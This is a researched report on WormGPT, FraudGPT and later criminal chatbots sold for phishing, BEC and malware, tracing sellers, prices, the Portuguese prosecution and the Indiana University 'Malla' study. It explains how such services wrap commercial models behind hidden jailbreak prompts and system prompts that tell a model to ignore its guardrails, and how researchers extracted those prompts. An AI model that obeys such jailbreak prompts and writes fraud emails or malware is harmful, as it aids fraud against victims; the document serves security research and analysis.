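# WormGPT, FraudGPT and the first criminal chatbots sold for phishing

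## WormGPT from launch to shutdown, March to August 2023

WormGPT was a paid chatbot that a seller on Hack Forums, a large English-language hacking forum, offered in the summer of 2023 as a ChatGPT for criminals. It was the first criminal chatbot to attract wide attention. A "criminal chatbot" here is any chatbot service that sellers advertise to criminals for fraud, phishing or malware, whatever runs behind it. FraudGPT and several imitators appeared within weeks. WormGPT lasted about six weeks, though other sellers were still using its name in 2026.

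Such a service runs on a large language model (LLM), a program that learns from huge amounts of text to continue or answer what a user types. Fluent text is useful to fraudsters because much fraud arrives in writing. Phishing means impersonating someone the victim trusts, in a message or on a web page, to obtain passwords, data or money. In business email compromise (BEC), the fraudster poses by email as a manager or supplier and gets an employee to send a payment. A BEC email may contain no virus or link, so its success depends heavily on whether the wording arouses suspicion. Warminsky explained in *By criminals, for criminals* that a fraudster who is not fluent in the victim's language may want help with the wording. Commercial chatbots typically block such requests.

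They do so with guardrails, the training and filters that make a chatbot refuse harmful requests. One way past them is a jailbreak, a prompt written to make a model ignore them. The best known in 2023 was "DAN", short for "Do Anything Now", which told ChatGPT to play a character without restrictions. As OpenAI disabled such prompts, users kept writing new ones. Sophos' *Cybercriminals can't agree on GPTs*, a survey of four criminal forums, notes that people also shared jailbreaks openly on social media, YouTube and websites that collected them.

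The other way is to use an uncensored model, one that answers harmful requests because nobody trained it to refuse them or because somebody removed that training. GPT-J never had such training. EleutherAI, a collective of open-source researchers, released it in 2021 for anyone to download. *WormGPT Variants Powered by Grok and Mixtral* (Simonovich, 2025) describes it as a GPT-3-style model with 6 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers set during training. (OpenAI's largest GPT-3 model had 175 billion.) EleutherAI trained GPT-J only to predict text, whereas OpenAI trained ChatGPT further to refuse some requests. A seller could therefore run GPT-J on a server and charge for access to an "uncensored" chatbot without having to remove any refusal training.

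A model that has only learned to continue text handles conversation poorly. It needs either a prompt that sets up the conversation or fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, chosen set of data. How much of this work WormGPT's makers did is one of the least certain things about it.

### The launch and the prices

A seller using the name "Last" announced WormGPT on Hack Forums in March 2023 as a project in development, according to *Hype vs. Reality*, Sancho and Ciancaglini's study of criminal forums for the security firm Trend Micro. He wanted it to give fast and stable replies of any length, avoid censorship and protect its users' privacy. He later said on another forum that he had started work in February. He put it on sale on 28 June, according to Outpost24's *Dark AI tools*.

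In a launch post quoted by KrebsOnSecurity (2023), Last offered an alternative to ChatGPT that "lets you do all sorts of illegal stuff", but disclaimed responsibility for anyone who did. According to the post, users could choose between "multiple AI models" and save their conversations, the chatbot would remember the context of a chat, and code formatting was coming. *What Happened to WormGPT and What Are Cybercriminals Using Now?* (Baron and Wojtyla, 2024) lists much the same features, some of them still in beta. Apart from the missing guardrails and the talk of privacy, this is roughly what any chatbot company would have advertised in 2023.

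In several posts on the sales thread, Last denied that he was selling an interface to a jailbroken ChatGPT. He wrote that jailbreaks were unreliable and that WormGPT was a fully customised system, free of any limit OpenAI might impose.

Reports give the same price for a year's access to WormGPT, but early press coverage, such as Tom's Hardware's *WormGPT Might Become Hackers' New Best Imaginary Friend*, gave a lower monthly price than other reports.

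| Source | One month | One year | Private setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sancho and Ciancaglini | €100 | €550 | €5,000 |
| Simonovich | €60 to €100 | €550 | about €5,000 |
| Tom's Hardware | €60 | €550 | not given |
| Outpost24, for a second vendor, "darkstux" | $90 | $850 | not given |

KrebsOnSecurity reports only that a licence cost €500 to €5,000, probably for a year's access at the low end and the private setup at the high end. None of these sources explains the difference in monthly prices, but Last may have raised the price during July or had more than one offer open.

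The second vendor makes it unclear who owned WormGPT. On 15 July, Last wrote that his developer was thinking of buying the whole project. A day later, a Telegram channel controlled by darkstux appeared, also selling WormGPT. On 21 July, Last announced that only his two forum threads were official and that everyone else was a reseller or a scammer. Outpost24 considers it a realistic possibility that Last had sold the project to darkstux, and that darkstux was the developer.

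The operation was also careless. Also on 21 July, a customer posted the address of the service's interface, which required no password, so anyone with the address could use WormGPT without paying. Last had been posting screenshots with the address of the customers' login page so poorly blotted out that Outpost24's analysts could reconstruct enough of it to find the server.

Buyers disagreed about whether WormGPT was any good. Baron and Wojtyla point to satisfied customers in the forum thread, while EM360Tech quotes one who found it "not worth any dime". Both are poor evidence, because the praise appeared in the seller's own sales thread and the complaint came from a single customer.

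### SlashNext's test

WormGPT became news on 13 July 2023, when SiliconANGLE published *Cybercriminals are using custom ‘WormGPT’ for business email compromise attacks* (2023). The article reported on a blog post from SlashNext, an email security company. Daniel Kelley, a self-described reformed black hat hacker who researched criminal forums with the company, wrote the post. Security Boulevard republished it in full as *WormGPT*.

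Kelley had gained access to the tool through a forum. He instructed it to write an email pressuring an account manager into paying a fraudulent invoice, and published a screenshot of the result. He called the email "remarkably persuasive but also strategically cunning" and the results "unsettling".

Kelley refers to tests in the plural but describes only one request and one email. He did not report giving the same request to ChatGPT, jailbroken or otherwise, or to plain GPT-J, and he did not compare the email with one written by a human fraudster. Nobody received the email, so the test did not measure how often people would fall for it. Kelley was the only judge, and his post ends by inviting readers to try SlashNext's product against business email compromise (BEC).

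The email may still have been good. But the test establishes only that WormGPT would write a fake-invoice email on request, as one would expect of a service without guardrails, and that one experienced person was impressed. When KrebsOnSecurity reproduced the email some weeks later, the first reader to comment found it laughable and another saw "pretty much all the red flags" of phishing. (They knew what they were looking at, of course, which a busy accounts clerk would not.)

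Kelley also argued that AI would give fraudsters faultless grammar and let less skilled people attempt BEC. His best evidence was a criminal's advice on a forum to write an email in one's own language, translate it, and then have ChatGPT make it more sophisticated and formal. Anyone with an ordinary ChatGPT account could try this without WormGPT.

Kelley's post also relays the seller's account of how WormGPT was made. He wrote that the tool was "allegedly" trained on a range of data with a concentration on malware, and that its author kept the data sets confidential. SOCRadar's *WormGPT* (2026) describes a forum thread from the same month in which a prospective buyer asked the developer about this. The developer named GPT-J and said that the training data came from several sources, with a focus on malware. He also said that users found it better at handling errors than GPT-3.5, the model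 then behind the free ChatGPT. Nobody outside the project is known to have examined the data, and Sancho and Ciancaglini wrote that they did not know which data set, if any, had been used for fine-tuning.

News reports repeated Kelley's claims without his qualifiers. He had used the word "allegedly" and written that the tool "presents itself" as something made for malicious activities. Warminsky reported, as the researchers' finding, that WormGPT ran on a version of GPT-J customised for such activities, and Tom's Hardware wrote that the model had been trained solely for black-hat code and tools. SiliconANGLE wrote that WormGPT was initially developed in 2021, which was the date of GPT-J. It also said the tool was "significantly increasing the success rate" of BEC attacks, although SlashNext had not measured a success rate. By Baron and Wojtyla's count, more than 100 news sites eventually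 covered the chatbot, one of them under a headline about WormGPT raiding banks.

On 14 July, the day after SlashNext's post, Last used the attention to advertise WormGPT to new buyers on Exploit, a Russian-language forum with a more professional membership, where he posted as "Laste". Kaseya's *WormGPT Chatbot Advertised to Aid Cybercriminals* describes the offer as a hosted "version 2" at €550 a year.

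### Krebs's article

On 8 August the journalist Brian Krebs published an investigation of Last on his site, KrebsOnSecurity. Last had changed his Hack Forums username several times, but the forum has a feature that reveals an account's earlier names. Krebs traced the account back to its original nickname and found social media accounts with the same nickname, which led him to a 23-year-old programmer in Portugal. The programmer agreed to talk when Krebs wrote to him. Last's old posts also showed that in August 2022 he had begun selling Arctic Stealer, a program that steals data and records keystrokes.

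The programmer said that about 200 customers had paid for WormGPT. He estimated that he had done only 30 to 35 percent of the work and other coders the rest. He also said that the service had used GPT-J since its launch and that the model had since become "5 or 6 times better", but he gave no measurement to support this.

He also undercut WormGPT's main selling point by telling Krebs that anyone who tested it could see that it had "no difference from any other uncensored AI or even chatgpt with jailbreaks". Its advantage, he said, was the size of its data set. This need not contradict his forum posts, since a system can be separate from ChatGPT and still do no better than a jailbroken version of it. But by his account, customers were paying extra only for the data set, which no outsider had seen. Sancho and Ciancaglini, who thought WormGPT was most likely the only real custom LLM on Hack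 Forums, cite this interview as their source that he had trained a GPT-J model, but in the published article he speaks of using one.

By then WormGPT's makers were adding guardrails. The programmer said that he and his colleagues had blocked murder, drug trafficking, kidnapping, child sexual abuse material, ransomware and financial crime. Within a month of SlashNext's post, they were also trying to block BEC, the use that had made WormGPT famous. Users could still ask for a BEC email, but the answer would usually be incomplete. At the end of July, they had complained about the press on their Telegram channel and announced, "We are uncensored, not blackhat!" The original sales thread disappeared, and new advertising presented WormGPT as a privacy-focused alternative to ChatGPT "without limits".

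In late July, Last was still telling a potential customer on the forums to ask WormGPT for malware in the programming language Rust, assuring him that it was "99% sure" to escape most antivirus programs. He offered no test results for this claim either. This sales pitch is hard to reconcile with the respectable product he described to Krebs, who did not try to explain the discrepancy.

### The closure

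In early August one of the developers announced the new restrictions on a forum, and a second post a day later closed the project. Sophos shows both posts. WormGPT closed within about a day of Krebs's article of 8 August. Sancho and Ciancaglini date the end of sales to that day, while Outpost24 dates the shutdown announcement to 9 August.

The developer said he closed WormGPT because of general media attention and the bad publicity it brought. Outpost24 sets out the order of events and leaves readers to judge whether he closed it because Krebs had identified him. The timing makes Krebs's article a likely trigger, but the stated reason was not merely a pretext, because the developers had already been retreating for weeks. They had complained about the press, deleted the thread and blocked some subjects.

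In the notice, the programmer repeated publicly what he had told Krebs. He wrote that WormGPT was "nothing more than an unrestricted ChatGPT" and that anyone could get the same results or better with a well-known jailbreak. A longer extract in Outpost24's account adds that, now that people knew he used GPT-J, they could run "the same uncensored model" themselves and expect similar output. He had an interest in talking the product up in June and in playing it down in the notice. Still, his statement fits what is known of GPT-J, a small model that was already two years old, and agrees with what he had said while the service was still for sale.

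Some customers were sorry to see WormGPT go, and at least one tried to buy the project moments after the shutdown was announced. Another complained on Hack Forums that his licence had stopped working. Users there and on the Russian-language forum XSS alleged that the whole thing had been a scam. Forum posts suggest that some people had bought a year's access or even a lifetime's, but the service ran for only 41 days. Nobody could inspect the fine-tuning, so it is unclear whether WormGPT offered anything beyond what anyone could download. Publicity had also hurt the product among criminals, and one XSS user advised avoiding it because so many journalists had written about it.

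### The prosecution in Portugal

Portugal's Polícia Judiciária later arrested a young man in the north of the country as the person responsible for developing WormGPT and seized the computer systems behind it, in an operation called "Neural Kill Switch", according to a report by the news agency Lusa carried by RTP Madeira. The police statement said that WormGPT let people with little technical knowledge produce malware almost instantly, and that its uses included corporate espionage and disinformation campaigns. The report gives no examples of any of these.

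On 12 November 2025 prosecutors charged the man with three counts of computer sabotage. Their notice of the charges, Ministério Público's *Sabotagem informática* (2025), does not name him. The prosecutors alleged that between mid-2022 and August 2023 he had produced, advertised and distributed three programs for disrupting computer systems, sometimes for payment and sometimes free. These included WormGPT and "Artic Stealer", evidently the data-stealing program that Krebs had found in Last's old sales threads. The charges were for making and supplying the programs, and the notice mentions no particular fraud or attack that anyone carried out with WormGPT.

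The prosecutors asked the court to confiscate €24,290 as the man's gain from all three programs. We can use that figure to roughly check his claim of 200 customers. If each had bought a single month, they would have paid between €12,000 and €20,000 in total; if each had bought a year, they would have paid €110,000. Either most customers bought about a month, much of the money went to his partners, or he had fewer customers than he said. Researchers at Indiana University later traced payments to WormGPT's addresses, which provides a separate check.

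Two Portuguese news reports from 2026 almost certainly concern the same man. *Jovem português criou um gémeo "mau" do ChatGPT* (Neto, 2026) reported in August that the FBI had investigated him too. *Cria um “ChatGPT do mal” e podia ter ganho milhões* (Laranjeira, 2026) reported on 16 October that he would not have to serve prison time. The court took into account that he had no criminal record, had confessed, had cooperated with the police and had stopped before he knew of any investigation. According to the headline, he could have made millions.

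## FraudGPT, the copycats and the later products named WormGPT

When WormGPT closed in August 2023, other sellers were already advertising rivals, and anyone could use its name. As far as researchers can tell, most of these sellers' products were wrappers, which pass the user's request to someone else's model, often with a hidden jailbreak added. A wrapper usually reaches that model through an API, the connection that companies such as OpenAI provide for other programs to use their models. Building a wrapper takes only a short program, whereas training a capable model takes months and a great deal of computing. A customer typing into a chat window cannot easily tell whether the product is a wrapper or the seller's own model.

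| Product | What the seller promised | Evidence at the time that it worked | Model behind it |
|---|---|---|---|
| FraudGPT, July 2023 | Unrestricted chatbot for phishing, malware and card fraud | Advertisements and demonstration videos | Unknown, probably a jailbroken commercial chatbot |
| DarkBART and DarkBERT, summer 2023 | Image input and training on the dark web | A video from the seller | Unknown, probably the same |
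| WolfGPT, July 2023 | Something better than WormGPT and ChatGPT | One screenshot | Possibly ChatGPT |
| XXXGPT, July 2023 | Custom bots from a team of five experts | None | Unknown |
| Evil-GPT, August 2023 | A $10 alternative to WormGPT | One forum user's account | Apparently an OpenAI model |
| BlackhatGPT, by May 2024 | A new criminal LLM | Demonstration videos, which researchers followed up | An OpenAI model |
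| xzin0vich-WormGPT, October 2024 | Uncensored AI for hacking | Phishing email and password-stealing script | Mixtral |
| keanu-WormGPT, February 2025 | An "Uncensored Assistant" | Phishing email and password-stealing script | Grok |
| KawaiiGPT, July 2025 | A free, custom-built model | Phishing email and simple attack scripts | DeepSeek, Gemini and Kimi-K2 |
| WormGPT 4, September 2025 | AI "without boundaries" | Simple ransomware script and ransom note | Undisclosed |
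| Luciferus, August 2026 | The seller's own 120-billion-parameter model | Malware code that nobody ran | Possibly Qwen |

### FraudGPT and its seller

Netenrich, a security analytics company, reported on FraudGPT on 25 July 2023, twelve days after SlashNext's post about WormGPT. The product had been circulating on Telegram since 22 July. The seller offered help with targeted phishing, tools for cracking software, and carding, the fraudulent use of payment cards. He charged from $200 a month to $1,700 a year.

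Netenrich's researchers also found that the seller had opened his Telegram channel on 23 June and claimed to be a verified vendor on six dark-web marketplaces. Operators of such marketplaces often vanish with their customers' money, and the researchers assumed he had moved to Telegram to avoid that risk.

They did not describe using FraudGPT, though. They cited the seller's promotional material for their claim that a criminal could use it to draft an email likely to make recipients click on a malicious link. Their report is good evidence of what he advertised, but it does not show that the product worked.

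The sales figures came from advertisements too. EM360Tech mentions a claim of thousands of proven sales and reviews. Sancho and Ciancaglini found that a Telegram channel called "Cashflow Cartel" claimed more than 3,000 "successful users" for AI services at $90 a month. The channel had begun advertising these services only on 22 July, at first without naming a product. Three thousand people paying for one month each would have brought in $270,000. WormGPT's maker had a head start of several weeks and far more publicity, but claimed about 200 customers.

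### DarkBART and DarkBERT

Daniel Kelley, who had tested WormGPT for SlashNext, then posed as a buyer and contacted "CanadianKingpin12", a seller promoting FraudGPT. The seller told him FraudGPT was significantly better than WormGPT and mentioned two more products, DarkBART and DarkBERT.

DarkBART was to be a criminal version of Bard, Google's chatbot at the time. According to Dark Reading's *'DarkBERT' GPT-Based Malware Trains Up on the Entire Dark Web*, the seller said that both products would connect to Google Lens, an image-recognition tool, so that users could send pictures with text. *New AI Threats Emerge as FraudGPT Creator Unleashes DarkBERT and DarkBART* (Basan, 2023) lists other abilities that Kelley took from the seller's video, including exploiting weaknesses in critical infrastructure and providing information on zero-day vulnerabilities, which are flaws that have no fix yet.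 Kelley relied on the video and the seller's statements, and does not appear to have used either product.

The South Korean data-intelligence firm S2W had made a real model called DarkBERT to fight cybercrime. S2W trained RoBERTa, an existing language model, on text from the dark web, and used the result internally to classify dark-web pages and detect stolen data. Outside the firm, S2W allowed only academic researchers to use it.

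CanadianKingpin12 claimed to have access to S2W's model, and Kelley speculated that he might have obtained it by posing as a researcher. Dark Reading instead reported that DarkBART would run on S2W's model, while the seller's own DarkBERT was wholly separate from it. S2W's model is based on RoBERTa, which is good at classifying text and filling in missing words but is not designed to hold a conversation or write long replies. Even a stolen copy would therefore have been a poor basis for a chatbot that writes fraud emails. Sancho and Ciancaglini thought the product on sale probably shared only a name with S2W's model.

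### Did one person make both WormGPT and FraudGPT?

Some press coverage suggested that the same person may have created both FraudGPT and WormGPT. Basan described CanadianKingpin12 as the creator of FraudGPT "and potentially also WormGPT". The idea came from Kelley, who had put it more cautiously. Security Boulevard's *After WormGPT and FraudGPT, DarkBERT and DarkBART are on the Horizon* (2023) quotes him as writing that the seller "didn't explicitly admit to being responsible for both". But Kelley found it plausible because the two chatbots had "foundational similarities" and the seller could arrange the sale of either.

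Both reasons are weak. Any two chatbots sold for writing phishing emails will look much alike, and a reseller can offer products by different makers. The administrator of Cashflow Cartel said he was only a reseller, and WormGPT had resellers too.

WormGPT's makers were already distancing themselves from crime, while CanadianKingpin12 was promising attacks on infrastructure. He promoted FraudGPT so openly for fraud that some hacking forums removed the threads about it, according to Basan. Nothing published connects the Portuguese programmer behind WormGPT with FraudGPT. Dark Reading called CanadianKingpin12 FraudGPT's inventor, but it is not clear whether he built it himself.

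### Trend Micro's doubts

On 27 July, Sancho and Ciancaglini saw four named products advertised on the Cashflow Cartel channel. FraudGPT cost $90 a month, less than half the price Netenrich had reported two days earlier. DarkBARD (the spelling varied) cost $100 a month, DarkBERT $110 a month, and DarkGPT $200 for lifetime access. The advertisements did not clearly explain what any of them did. By August the administrator had removed all the offers, and no later posts there mentioned them.

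The two researchers thought it very unlikely that these were four new language models. WormGPT's makers had needed months to produce one customised model, and four would have multiplied the work and the computing costs. The researchers also found no concrete proof that any of the four worked. Even for FraudGPT, the best known, they found only promotional material and the seller's demonstration videos.

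They guessed that the products were wrappers that sent requests to ChatGPT or Bard through stolen accounts, with a jailbreak added. DarkGPT's one-off price fits this, since a seller who had to keep paying for computing would be unlikely to charge only once. But they did not report buying any of the four products, and an outright scam would have left much the same evidence. In 2024 they listed FraudGPT as a possible scam, even though one advertisement gave the size of its training data.

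### The cheaper copycats and "jailbreak-as-a-service"

Three more products appeared within two weeks, apparently unrelated to one another or to FraudGPT. On 28 July a Telegram channel advertised WolfGPT in Arabic as "an ominous AI creation in Python". Sancho and Ciancaglini found only a screenshot of it and a public code repository for a ChatGPT wrapper, which may be unrelated. XXXGPT appeared a day later on the forum XSS at $90 a month, and nobody there replied with a question or a review.

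Evil-GPT went on sale on BreachForums, another criminal forum, on 9 August, just as WormGPT was closing. It cost $10. A forum user who said he had tried it reported that it needed an OpenAI key, the code that identifies a paying user of OpenAI's API, so it was evidently a wrapper. Another user pointed out that this need not make it useless. If the seller supplied a key that led back to someone else, along with a jailbreak that currently worked, $10 might be a bargain. (Researchers at Indiana University later tested some of these copycats.)

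The same two Trend Micro researchers confirmed a case in May 2024. *Back to the Hype*, published under their team's current name, TrendAI, covers BlackhatGPT, whose seller presented it as a new criminal LLM and showed videos of it writing malicious code and scam scripts. The researchers connected to an internet address visible in one video and found only a chat page that sent a jailbreak prompt to OpenAI's API.

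They called this kind of product "jailbreak-as-a-service". The customer gets an anonymous connection to a commercial model, a promise of privacy and a jailbreak that the seller keeps up to date. The updates are useful because OpenAI and Google keep disabling jailbreaks, and the anonymity is useful to someone who does not want to ask ChatGPT for phishing emails from his own account. Some sellers, including those behind EscapeGPT and LoopGPT, openly advertised working jailbreaks of OpenAI's models. LoopGPT's seller had set it up on FlowGPT, a legitimate site where anyone can choose a model and write its system prompt, the standing instructions that a chatbot's operator adds to every conversation.

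TrendAI had seen no further attempt to build a real criminal LLM since WormGPT. It attributed this to the expense of training a new model when jailbreaking an existing one still worked.

### The name returns

WormGPT was back on sale by mid-2024. Sancho and Ciancaglini, in *Surging Hype*, found criminal shops offering an "original" version 1, an "advanced" version 2 and an "ultimate" version 3, with no explanation of how they differed. They could not tell whether the new versions continued the old project or had only taken its name. The numbering does not settle this, because although Last himself had offered a "version 2" in July 2023, anyone who had read his posts could have continued the sequence. DarkBERT had also returned, and sellers now offered both as apps with an optional "Siri kit", apparently for voice control.

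Two later products are better understood, because Simonovich, a researcher at the security company Cato Networks, got access to them. A seller called "xzin0vich" advertised the first on BreachForums on 26 October 2024, and its Telegram channel grew to about 7,500 members. Another seller, "keanu", advertised the second there on 25 February 2025. Customers used both products through Telegram. Simonovich asked each for a phishing email and a script to collect passwords from a Windows 11 computer, and each produced the email and the script. Unlike most 2023 products, these did at least part of what their sellers promised.

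He then used jailbreaks on the criminal chatbots to find out which models they ran on. According to CyberScoop's *Researchers say AI hacking tools sold online were powered by Grok, Mixtral*, he got keanu's bot to reproduce the first 200 tokens, or word fragments, it had processed, which is where a system prompt appears. The output identified the model as Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, and the system prompt instructed it to ignore Grok's guardrails. A few days later he extracted a different system prompt, to which keanu had added instructions not to reveal it.

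The system prompt of xzin0vich's bot included an instruction not to answer as "the standard Mixtral model", a model from the French company Mistral AI. The bot also gave technical details that match Mixtral's design, for example that two of its "experts", specialised parts of the network, handle each token. Simonovich was highly confident that the bot ran on Mixtral. The system prompt is the stronger evidence, because a seller has no obvious reason to write instructions about Mixtral for some other model. The technical details are weaker because a chatbot cannot inspect its own design and may repeat published specifications or make them up. Simonovich also thought it likely that xzin0vich had fine-tuned the model on criminal data, but his report contains no direct evidence of that.

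The Record's *Researchers say cybercriminals are using jailbroken AI tools from Mistral and xAI* explains that anyone can download Mixtral and run it on their own server, where Mistral AI cannot switch it off. Grok, however, runs on xAI's computers, so xAI could look for such system prompts and cancel the seller's access, though the seller could open another account. Neither company responded to The Record's requests for comment.

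Both news reports give the price of such tools as about €550 a year. Simonovich's own report gives that as the price of the original WormGPT, so it is probably not what xzin0vich or keanu charged.

### WormGPT 4 and KawaiiGPT

Another product named WormGPT went on sale around 27 September 2025, on Telegram and on forums such as DarknetArmy. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, calls it WormGPT 4, after its Telegram channel, to distinguish it from the others. It cost $50 a month, $175 a year or $220 for lifetime access, which is less than half of what Last had charged for one year. The channel had 571 subscribers, but people could subscribe without buying the product, so it may have had far fewer customers.

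The researchers asked WormGPT 4 for a program that would encrypt all the PDF files on a Windows computer. They received a script, which they called functional but rudimentary, and then a ransom note with a 72-hour deadline. They also said it wrote convincing phishing emails, but did not show one. The developers would neither confirm nor deny that they had trained their own model. They offered the full source code for a few hundred dollars, and it is hard to believe that someone who had paid to train a valuable model would sell it for that price.

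KawaiiGPT, which Unit 42 first identified in July 2025, was free for anyone to download from GitHub, the code-sharing site, and the researchers often had it running in less than five minutes. It wrote them a basic phishing email from an imaginary bank, a basic ransom note, and two basic scripts, one for moving between computers on a network and one for stealing saved emails. Its creator reported more than 500 registered users, and 180 people had joined his Telegram channel by early November.

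Unit 42 presented WormGPT 4 and KawaiiGPT as "purpose-built" models, which is doubtful for WormGPT 4 and apparently wrong for KawaiiGPT. KawaiiGPT's creator claimed to have built his own model, but Ciancaglini and Sancho found in *An Update on the State of Criminal AI* that the product was an API wrapper that relied on commercial models, including DeepSeek, Google's Gemini and Kimi-K2.

### Is there a link to the original WormGPT?

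Nobody who has examined the later WormGPTs has reported a connection to the original. At the end of 2025, Ciancaglini and Sancho called the likelihood that any of them descended from it "vanishingly small". Rapid7's *Criminal AI-as-a-Service in 2026* (2026) goes further, stating that the modern variants share "zero code" with the original, but the security company does not describe a comparison, and the original code is not known to be public. At least the models behind the two bots that Simonovich examined must be new, because neither Grok nor Mixtral had come out when WormGPT closed. An indirect connection between some other version and the original is harder to exclude, because Last may have sold the project to darkstux.

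Other people have used the name without offering much of a chatbot. Ciancaglini and Sancho found a WormGPT-themed website that asked for investment and claimed to have raised over $3 million from 147 backers, a figure they doubted. In August 2026, OSV's *MAL-2026-13466* (2026), an entry in a public database of unsafe software, reported malicious code in "wormgpt-cli", a package that programmers could download from the JavaScript library npm. The uploader presumably hoped to infect people looking for WormGPT.

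### The market in 2026

By 2026, criminal chatbots had become cheaper and the market more stable. Ciancaglini and Sancho no longer saw new brands every week, and jailbreak-as-a-service still dominated. They found no criminal group running a model it had built itself. The operator of Xanthorox charged $300 a month and claimed to run an uncensored model on his own hardware, but an examination showed that the service passed requests to one or more mainstream models from providers such as Google.

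The FraudGPT name was also still in use. Rapid7 found a website for it in June 2026 and described the product as a basic wrapper around jailbroken commercial models. The company believes FraudGPT began as a standalone model, but nobody had demonstrated that in 2023. Rapid7 also found people selling stolen accounts for ordinary AI services, which give criminals direct access to the commercial models.

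New products kept appearing, and in August the security company Trellix reported on one called MessiahGPT, whose seller promised help with ransomware, phishing kits and malware (Ticong, 2026, *‘MessiahGPT’ AI Service Promises Ransomware, Phishing Kits, and Malware*). It cost eight dollars a month (Antipov, 2026, *ChatGPT для плохих парней*).

Later that month Sophos found Luciferus for sale on the forum Exploit. *Uncensored AI sold on hacking forum as alternative to ChatGPT and Claude* (Markovic, 2026) reports that the seller asked $35 to $75 a month on the forum but $22 to about $47 on his own website. He claimed to have a proprietary model with 120 billion parameters. Sophos thought, with low confidence, that it was Qwen, a free model family from the Chinese company Alibaba. When Sophos researchers asked Luciferus for a simple program to control someone else's computer remotely, it supplied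 code, which they did not run.

The clearest look inside such a service came in December 2026, from a study of leaked source code by the Russian security company Positive Technologies and ITMO University in St Petersburg. Press reports do not name the service. According to Коммерсантъ's *В даркнете продают обычные нейросети под видом «хакерского ИИ» за $60–700* (2026), it ran on a free model from Mistral AI, with a system prompt that told it to play an AI without restrictions, and drew its answers from publicly available articles on cybersecurity. The seller had also advertised automatic network scanning and viruses that rewrite themselves, but neither feature existed.

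More than 4,000 people had registered with this service and about 200 had paid, or one in twenty, so user counts can overstate the number of buyers. In February 2026 someone posted what was supposedly the customer database of wormgpt.ai, a website that, according to SOCRadar, has no verifiable connection to the original developer. It listed more than 19,000 users, but even if the data are genuine, most of them may never have bought anything.

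## The Indiana University study of 212 malicious chatbots

Most early reports on criminal chatbots relied on advertisements, and researchers who got access usually tried one product with one or two requests. Four computer scientists at Indiana University Bloomington set out to obtain the services on sale in 2023 and give them all the same requests. Their paper, *Malla* (Lin, Cui and colleagues, 2024), is named after their term for a malicious application built on an LLM. They posted a first version in January 2024 and presented the final one at the USENIX Security conference in August.

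### The sample and the failed purchases

The team searched nine underground markets and forums for 145 terms related to language models. The search covered the period from 30 November 2022, the day OpenAI released ChatGPT, to 12 October 2023, and returned 13,353 listings. Only 25 of them advertised a criminal chatbot, and these offered 14 services in total. Sellers promised that all 14 could produce malicious code and that ten could produce phishing emails.

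The other 198 chatbots in the study, 93 percent of the total, were free. They came from FlowGPT, the public site that LoopGPT's seller had used, and Poe, a similar site run by Quora. The bar for counting these chatbots as malicious was low. The team sent malicious requests to suspicious-looking chatbots on both sites, three times each, and counted a chatbot as malicious if at least one of the three answers was usable.

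On FlowGPT, the malicious bots averaged 10,603 uses each, compared with 3,846 each for 100 popular ordinary bots. Lin and colleagues found this alarming, but the usage counter does not record what people asked for, and many people who want an unrestricted chatbot have no interest in crime.

The team obtained nine of the 14 paid services, seven by buying them and two as free samples. The seller of DarkBERT became suspicious when the researchers asked how well it worked, and refused to sell. The team also paid for WormGPT, FraudGPT and BLACKHATGPT in cryptocurrency. According to all three websites, buyers would automatically receive access by email, but nothing arrived, so the study did not test WormGPT or FraudGPT, the two best-known products.

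The team may not have been dealing with WormGPT's maker, so WormGPT itself was not necessarily a scam. The sales page they used was titled "WormGPT v4 is here!", whereas Last had been advertising a version 2 in July. They collected answers from the other services in September and October 2023, and if they tried to buy WormGPT around then, the original had already closed. Kaspersky (2023) found websites and Telegram advertisements that appeared to sell fake access to WormGPT, some of them for cryptocurrency.

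### What ran behind the services

Some sellers supplied source code, which the researchers read. For services that ran on a website, the team monitored the network traffic. EscapeGPT's traffic, for example, contained the text "model=gpt-3.5-turbo" and "jailbreak=gpt-evil".

The evidence for three services was incomplete, so the team trained a classifier to recognise which of six models had written an answer. It scored 0.87 for both precision and recall in testing, and its results agreed with the other evidence. But it could not have identified a model outside those six.

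Six of the nine services ran on OpenAI models. FreedomGPT used Luna AI Llama2 Uncensored, a free model that anyone could download, and CodeGPT and MakerGPT relied on jailbreak prompts. Evil-GPT and WolfGPT passed requests to Davinci-003 and Davinci-002, older OpenAI models that would answer them without a jailbreak. Lin and colleagues class these two models as uncensored, although customers could reach them only through OpenAI's API.

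The team also checked whether customers could have got the same results for free. They collected 744 published jailbreak prompts, found that 96 still worked on GPT-3.5, and used those 96 to request malicious code. They compared the results with code from five of the paid services. On average, each service's code was slightly more similar to code from the free prompts than to code from the other services. In one example, the paid and free programs were identical except for the comments.

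### Growth and decline

The first listing, for CodeGPT, appeared on Hack Forums on 12 April 2023. The number of listings rose from 2 to 12 during July and August, when WormGPT was in the news. The sample contains only 25 listings, and a single seller posted 11 of them.

Prices ranged from $0.78 for 50 messages with DarkGPT to $199 a month for BLACKHATGPT. Lin and colleagues point out that a ready-made computer worm cost $399 on the same kind of forum. A chatbot looks cheap by comparison, but the code it writes may not run.

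By March 2024 only four of the nine services still worked: CodeGPT, MakerGPT, XXXGPT and FreedomGPT. OpenAI had retired both Davinci models on 4 January, which stopped WolfGPT, Evil-GPT and DarkGPT from working. The websites for BadGPT and EscapeGPT had shut down. But 24 of the 25 advertisements were still up, so anyone counting advertisements would have greatly overestimated the number of working services.

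Later research suggests that interest in these services did not recover. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (2026), a study of cybercrime forums, found that discussion of them had fallen since early 2024 and that users mostly talked about jailbreaking mainstream models instead. Three of the four Indiana researchers returned to the forums for a study of uncensored models, *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025), which found 32 relevant listings among 16,106 from three forums. Twenty promoted a chatbot, and in the other 12, experienced users explained how to build one at home.

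### How much did WormGPT earn?

The *Malla* team identified one Bitcoin and one Ethereum address that WormGPT used and looked up their incoming payments, which are public. They counted 84 payments between 20 July and 12 September 2023 and put the total at $28,325.

| | Bitcoin | Ethereum | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payments | 27 | 57 | 84 |
| Coins received | 0.2414 | 2.4116 | |
| Value according to the paper | $26,783 | $1,542 | $28,325 |
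| Average payment on that basis | $992 | $27 | $337 |
| Value at coin prices of 13 October 2023 | about $6,460 | about $3,720 | about $10,180 |
| Average payment on that basis | $239 | $65 | $121 |

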